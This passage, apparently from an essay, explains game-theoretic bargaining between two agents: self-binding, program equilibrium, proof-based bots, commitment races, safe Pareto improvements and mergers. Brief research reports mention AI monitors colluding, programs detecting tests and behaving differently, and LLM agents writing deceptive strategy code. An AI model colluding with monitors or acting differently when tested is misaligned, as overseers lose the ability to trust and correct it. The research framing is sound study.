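Ben's partners could also keep two scores for him, one for whether he tried to do what he agreed to do and another for whether he succeeded. If he warns them in time that a job is beyond him, the failure should lower only the second score.

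## Changing oneself to settle the disagreement

Records and checks help Ben predict what Ada will do with his money. Ada can also make her actions easier to predict by changing herself so that she no longer wants to run plan A, or no longer can. Such a change lasts, whereas an agent that gives way to its partner for one task may return to its old habits afterwards.

### Four changes in a single meeting

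Suppose Ada and Ben meet once, with the original payoffs, and Ada can change herself before Ben decides whether to pay.

| Change | When Ada carries out plan B | What else it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She adopts Ben's goal | Always, because she now values plan B at 9 and plan A at 3 | She pursues his goal in her dealings with everyone else |
| She adds his payoff, multiplied by a weight *w*, to her own | When *w* is at least 1, so that his payoff counts fully as hers | She accepts worse terms from him in other deals |
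| She binds herself, so that switching to plan A costs her something | When switching costs at least 6 | She may be stuck with plan B if it turns out badly |
| She merges with Ben into one decision-maker | When it gives his payoff at least as much weight as hers | Neither can easily leave |

(The table assumes that ties go to plan B.)

If Ada puts a weight of *w* on Ben's payoff, she values plan A at 9 + 3*w* and plan B at 3 + 9*w*. Moderate concern for him isn't enough on its own, because at *w* = 0.5 she still prefers plan A by 10.5 to 7.5. But it reduces the penalty she needs to 6(1 − *w*), so a weight of 0.5 combined with a 3-point penalty would be enough.

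If Ben believes Ada has changed, she gets 3 instead of 1, judged by her original goal, if the change is real, and 9 if she is only pretending. Ben should pay if he thinks the probability that the change is real is at least 1/6, the same threshold as for a promise. If the change is a merger that would choose between the plans by tossing a fair coin, the threshold is 1/3, because a real merger is worth only 6 to him.

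Suppose Ben starts out 5% sure that Ada's change is real. To raise that to 1/6, he needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.8. A test that a changed Ada always passes would provide this if an unchanged Ada passed it no more than about 26% of the time.

Ada could also adopt Ben's belief, even without evidence that she is wrong. In the version where both want the better plan, suppose Ben gives plan A only a 0.1 chance of being better, so he keeps his money. If Ada adopts his belief, she will choose plan B and he will pay. By her original estimate of 0.98, she gets 3.12, which is better than no deal. But she would take the new belief into every other decision, and she could have got the same deal by binding herself to plan B and keeping her opinion.

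Some agents can rely on an outside enforcer to bind them. In one version of Wyse and colleagues' board game, a program transferred the promised chip automatically, and a player who no longer had the chip scored 0 for the game. In another, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and a separate model reread the negotiation at every turn to decide which moves the contract covered. Without an enforcer, an agent can try to bind itself through its own program and let its partner read that program.

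### Agents that read each other's programs

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that two programs that can read each other can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example that amounts to two lines:

```
If my partner's program is identical to mine: cooperate
Otherwise: defect
```

If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, so neither can do better by replacing only their own program. Tennenholtz called a pair of programs with this property a *program equilibrium*.

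Ada and Ben could both submit the same program, which covers both roles. If the partner's program is identical, their program pays when acting for Ben and carries out plan B when acting for Ada. Otherwise, it keeps the money when acting for Ben and carries out plan A when acting for Ada. They would get (3, 9) in a single meeting without a court.

Exact matching is brittle. If Ben's programmer adds a space or renames a variable, the two programs no longer match and the deal fails, even though both would have kept it.

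*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a later program that avoids this, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). It cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that its partner will cooperate with it. The exact wording of the partner's code no longer matters, and nobody can exploit DupocBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

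Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot find a proof that they cooperate, and so cooperate, if the limit on proof length is high enough. This looks circular, because each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that it cooperates, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, explains how such a proof is possible. Roughly, if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement. The theorem is relevant here because DupocBot's code guarantees that a short enough proof of its cooperation would make it cooperate.

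CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though this rule sounds friendlier, because the self-fulfilling prediction is now that both will defect. Duclaux and colleagues also proved that when CupodBot meets DupocBot with the same length limit, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects.

A program can also simulate its partner's program to predict what the partner would do. Two programs that simulate each other could run forever, so a method published by Caspar Oesterheld in 2019 gives each program a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise, the program copies its partner's simulated action. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 levels on average.

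Reading each other's programs solves the problem of broken promises, but Ada and Ben still have to choose which deal to program. As in the folk theorem, any lottery that both prefer to no deal can be stable.

### When only part of the program is visible

Ben may see only some of what determines Ada's behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, the stable outcomes (leaving aside randomised choices) are the same as if neither could see the other's program. For example, Ben learns nothing useful by testing Ada's program if it can detect a test and behave differently afterwards.

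With partial visibility, more information usually helps agents cooperate. In experiments with eight programs playing the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rose with the amount each program knew about its partner, except in narrow ranges where the programs knew little. Duclaux and colleagues warn that AI systems assigned to check one another could use the same visibility to collude.

Modern AI systems also don't have a short program that another agent could prove things about. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests using language models as approximate interpreters of a partner's strategy.

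*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models understand strategies written as code. The models read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' telltale names were hidden and 84% when nearly all names were scrambled.

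If Ben could read Ada's program that well, a favourable reading would multiply his odds by about 7, and he could pay even if he had started only 3% sure of her. But this assumes that his mistakes are random, and Ada could write her program so that he misreads it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents built on the model Kimi-K2 play each other over ten matches, writing a program for each match after seeing the partner's previous one. Only agents told to deceive where it helped often wrote programs meant to mislead, and they didn't do much better than their opponents. The programs examined the partner's code most in the first match and much less later, when the agents had seen how the partner played. Visible code didn't reliably favour honesty in a simulation of which agents would spread. Plain score-maximisers won a coin-collecting game, while either honest or deceptive agents could take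 over in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The strategies can also be written in ordinary language. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), one player reads the other's published strategy, then chooses between splitting a sum equally and taking all of it. Glass used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge what each strategy implied. The highest scorer among nine strategies shared with exactly those that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. Four strategies, including one called "conditional cooperator", took from the one that always shared.

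Unlike exact matching, a language model can recognise the same intention in different words, but Glass notes that it sometimes misreads a cooperative strategy. The game also favours cooperators. If the sum is 60, a share is worth about five times as much to the receiver as the giver loses. Claude carried out the strategies, so nobody could publish one and follow another, as Ben fears Ada will.

### Showing a secret only to a committed partner

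Ben may be unwilling to prove what his other offer is worth if the proof would also expose a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries on the verge of war. The first would accept a fair division of territory if it could be sure how strong the second's army was. The second could let inspectors in, but they would also find its weak point, which the first could then attack. So a strong country may refuse inspection and fight.

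Their solution is to reveal the secret only to a partner that has committed to the deal. Each side submits a device, such as a program, that decides both what to reveal and what to do. A partner that submits any device other than the agreed one learns nothing and is punished.

In the earlier example, Ada's final offer failed three times in ten, and each failure lost the two of them 4 points in total. Conditional disclosure could therefore recover 1.2 points on average.

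DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible deal that gives each agent at least what it could secure if the others punished it. They assume that agents can prove what their secrets are, start with the same probabilities for what those secrets might be, trust a shared source of random numbers and can't escape their commitments. Each device in the main proof recognises only exact copies of the devices it expects, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct a version that uses simulation.

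### Races to commit first

Ada and Ben can also commit to demands that clash. Suppose Ada can bind herself to accept nothing less than an 80% chance of plan A, and Ben can bind himself to fund only plan B. If neither commits, they accept Nash's lottery, and if only one commits, the other gives way.

| | Ben stays flexible | Ben insists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ada stays flexible** | 4.5, 7.5 | 3, 9 |
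| **Ada insists** | 7.8, 4.2 | 1, 4 |

Ada does better by insisting if she thinks Ben is more than 38% likely to stay flexible. Ben's threshold for insisting is only 12%, because a clash gives him almost as much as giving way does. If each thinks the other is 50% likely to stay flexible, both insist and they reach no deal.

Each agent therefore wants to commit first. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that readable programs can worsen this by making aggressive commitments more credible.

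Some people expect very capable agents to avoid these *commitment races*, since both can see that a clash is wasteful. Sceptics reply that committing can be a reasonable gamble even if it turns out badly, as the 38% and 12% thresholds show. More skill helps agents calculate the odds, but it doesn't make them want the same deal.

One proposed solution is to make a fair demand and refuse unfair offers just often enough that the other agent gains nothing by making them. If Ben thinks Nash's lottery is fair, he could refuse Ada's 80% demand about half the time. She would then average slightly less than the 4.5 she gets from Nash's lottery. But this deters her only if she takes his policy into account before she commits. If she expects most agents to give in to a demand they can't influence, she may commit without considering his policy.

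Optimists answer that very capable agents might reason so similarly that each could expect the other to choose the same fair policy. But two agents with the same principles can still form different ideas of what most agents will accept if they learn from different partners. They may also have to bargain before they are capable enough to converge.

In another proposal, each agent lists a series of fallback deals, each worse for both agents than the one before, until the same deal appears on both lists. Neither agent gains by starting with a greedier demand. But an agent that is confident its partner would otherwise give way may refuse to take part, because the partner will bargain harder once a failure does less harm.

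The sceptics seem right about commitments that take effect before the other side can check them. If commitments are visible as soon as they are made, a clash is less likely, but the faster agent has an advantage. Ben would accept Ada's 80% demand if he saw it before committing himself, because 4.2 is better than 4.

### Making a clash less costly

Ada and Ben might reduce the damage from a clash without agreeing on who should give way. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies people who leave their bargaining to representatives. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves nobody worse off, however the representatives would have bargained without the change.

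Two countries want a desert that contains oil, and each lets a commission decide whether to invade or only defend itself. If both invade, each country gets −3. If only one invades, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both only defend themselves, each gets 1.

The countries could instead tell their commissions not to raise an army, only to claim the desert or give it up, and to treat competing claims as if they were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same decisions. But if both claim the desert, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3. Each country gives these instructions only if the other does too, since an army would easily defeat an unarmed country.

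Ada and Ben could use the same idea by tossing a fair coin between the plans whenever their representatives' demands clash. They would each average 6 instead of getting 1 and 4. The representatives must still value a clash at 1 and 4, because if they valued it at 6, both would always insist.

This requires two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the partner does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels or the scale of their payoffs. Programs could probably meet the second assumption more easily than people, who might be bolder if they knew no war would follow.

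Agents don't always need to give their representatives different values. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments whose breach the partner can see afterwards, such as giving up certain actions. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), the players make the same strategic choices with tokens, and commit to actions and side payments that depend on the result. In one example, this moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so a clash gives each player −2 instead of −9. This approach wouldn't help Ada and Ben here, because all three agreements in their table already share out the full 12 points, so neither can gain without the other losing.

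*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes another approach, in which programs first work out how they would have bargained and then replace a wasteful result with one that is better for both.

An agent can also reduce the harm from threats by giving its successor a *surrogate goal*. Suppose Ada builds a successor that cares about protecting a worthless statue slightly more than about her original goal. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor now does best by threatening the statue, and if they carry out the threat, Ada's original goal doesn't suffer.

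A research agenda by the Center on Long-Term Risk gives several reasons why agents might still refuse such arrangements. A partner may demand more once a clash would be less harmful, whether or not that partner joins the arrangement, and the two agents may prefer different safe improvements. Ben could agree to take part only if Ada makes the same demands she would have made had he refused, but he would then have to verify what those demands would have been. Developers can also rule out surrogate goals by accident if they forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval and nobody is available to approve the change.

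### Merging into one decision-maker

If Ada and Ben merge into one agent, neither has to trust the other to keep a deal, but the merged agent needs a goal. The usual proposal is that it maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs. If Ada and Ben have different beliefs, the weights shift over time, as in Critch's work.

Participants in an online debate about merging discussed the example of Alice and Bob, who each value every extra cake as much as the last. If the merged agent gives one person's payoff more weight, that person gets all the cakes. With equal weights, every division of the cakes scores the same, so a tiny incentive could send them all to one person. Ada and Ben have the same problem with their original payoffs. More weight on Ada's payoff always leads to plan A and more weight on Ben's always leads to plan B, while with equal weights the plans tie at 12.

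A coin toss would be fairer, but the merged agent has no reason to prefer it to both plans, and whoever loses the toss has a reason to back out. The participant who gave the example proposes *coalitional agency* instead, in which the parts of a merged agent remain partly separate. They could make fairness between them a factor in its decisions, and each could keep some power in case the other stopped respecting its interests.

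Other participants thought the cake example made weighted sums look worse than they are. Suppose 12 units of flour will make 12 cakes for one person or 6 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the one who would get 12. Alice, one of the two, averages 6 cakes if all the flour always goes to whoever gets more cakes from it, but only 4.5 if they always split the flour equally. Before they know who that will be, both prefer the first rule.

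The choice is also less extreme when a good compromise exists. If combining A's site with B's timetable gives Ada and Ben 8 points each, the merged agent chooses that plan unless it weights one of their scores more than five times as heavily as the other.

In theory, if Ada and Ben hold the same beliefs and can use lotteries, they could improve on any merger that doesn't maximise some weighted sum of their utilities. One reply is that the best joint plan may require giving one agent complete control, which the other has good reason to refuse. Countries similarly accept some inefficiency from democratic competition because they don't trust anyone with unlimited power. This distrust seems a stronger reason for Ada and Ben to keep some separate power than the indifference in the cake example.

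They could build the merged agent together, watch each step and then hand over their resources to it. But if its goals are somewhere inside a neural network, Ben may not be able to tell what it will do by watching its construction.

Ada could also change herself before the merger to get better terms. Suppose she makes herself resent plan B so much that it is worth 0 to her instead of 3. She would then prefer no deal to plan B, and because the preference would be real, she could prove it. Nash's rule would raise the chance of plan A from 25% to 47%. Measured by her original goal, her payoff would rise from 4.5 to 5.8, while Ben's would fall from 7.5 to 6.2. Preventing this would require basing the terms on the goals she had before bargaining began, perhaps using old records.

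### Who has to change

Ada needs to give Ben's payoff full weight before she will carry out plan B, but Ben needs to give hers a weight of only 1/8 before he will fund plan A, because that plan lowers his payoff by 1 point and raises hers by 8. Either change raises their total payoff to 12, so Ada can argue that Ben should change because he needs to change less. But judged by their original goals, Ada's payoff rises from 1 to 3 if she changes, and Ben's falls from 4 to 3 if he does.

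An agent that has become accommodating is also easy to exploit. If Ben gives Ada's payoff a weight of one half, he will fund plan A even when he gains nothing from it. He may then agree to further changes that his original self would have refused. He could make his concern for Ada conditional on her having the same concern for him, as the most successful strategy in Glass's game did with sharing.

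Agents can also put pressure on each other without asking for anything. If agents with simple, readable goals can merge more easily and gain power by merging, others may simplify their goals to compete, before they understand what they are giving up. Participants in the merging debate disagreed about how strong this pressure would be, because agents with complex goals share an interest in limiting it.

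Ada should prefer changes she can undo if circumstances change. If she makes herself unable to run plan A and plan B becomes worthless after Ben has paid, both get nothing. If she instead faced a 6-point penalty for running plan A, she would switch to it and they would get 3 each. If the penalty didn't apply when Ben agreed to the switch, she would get 9 and he would still get 3.
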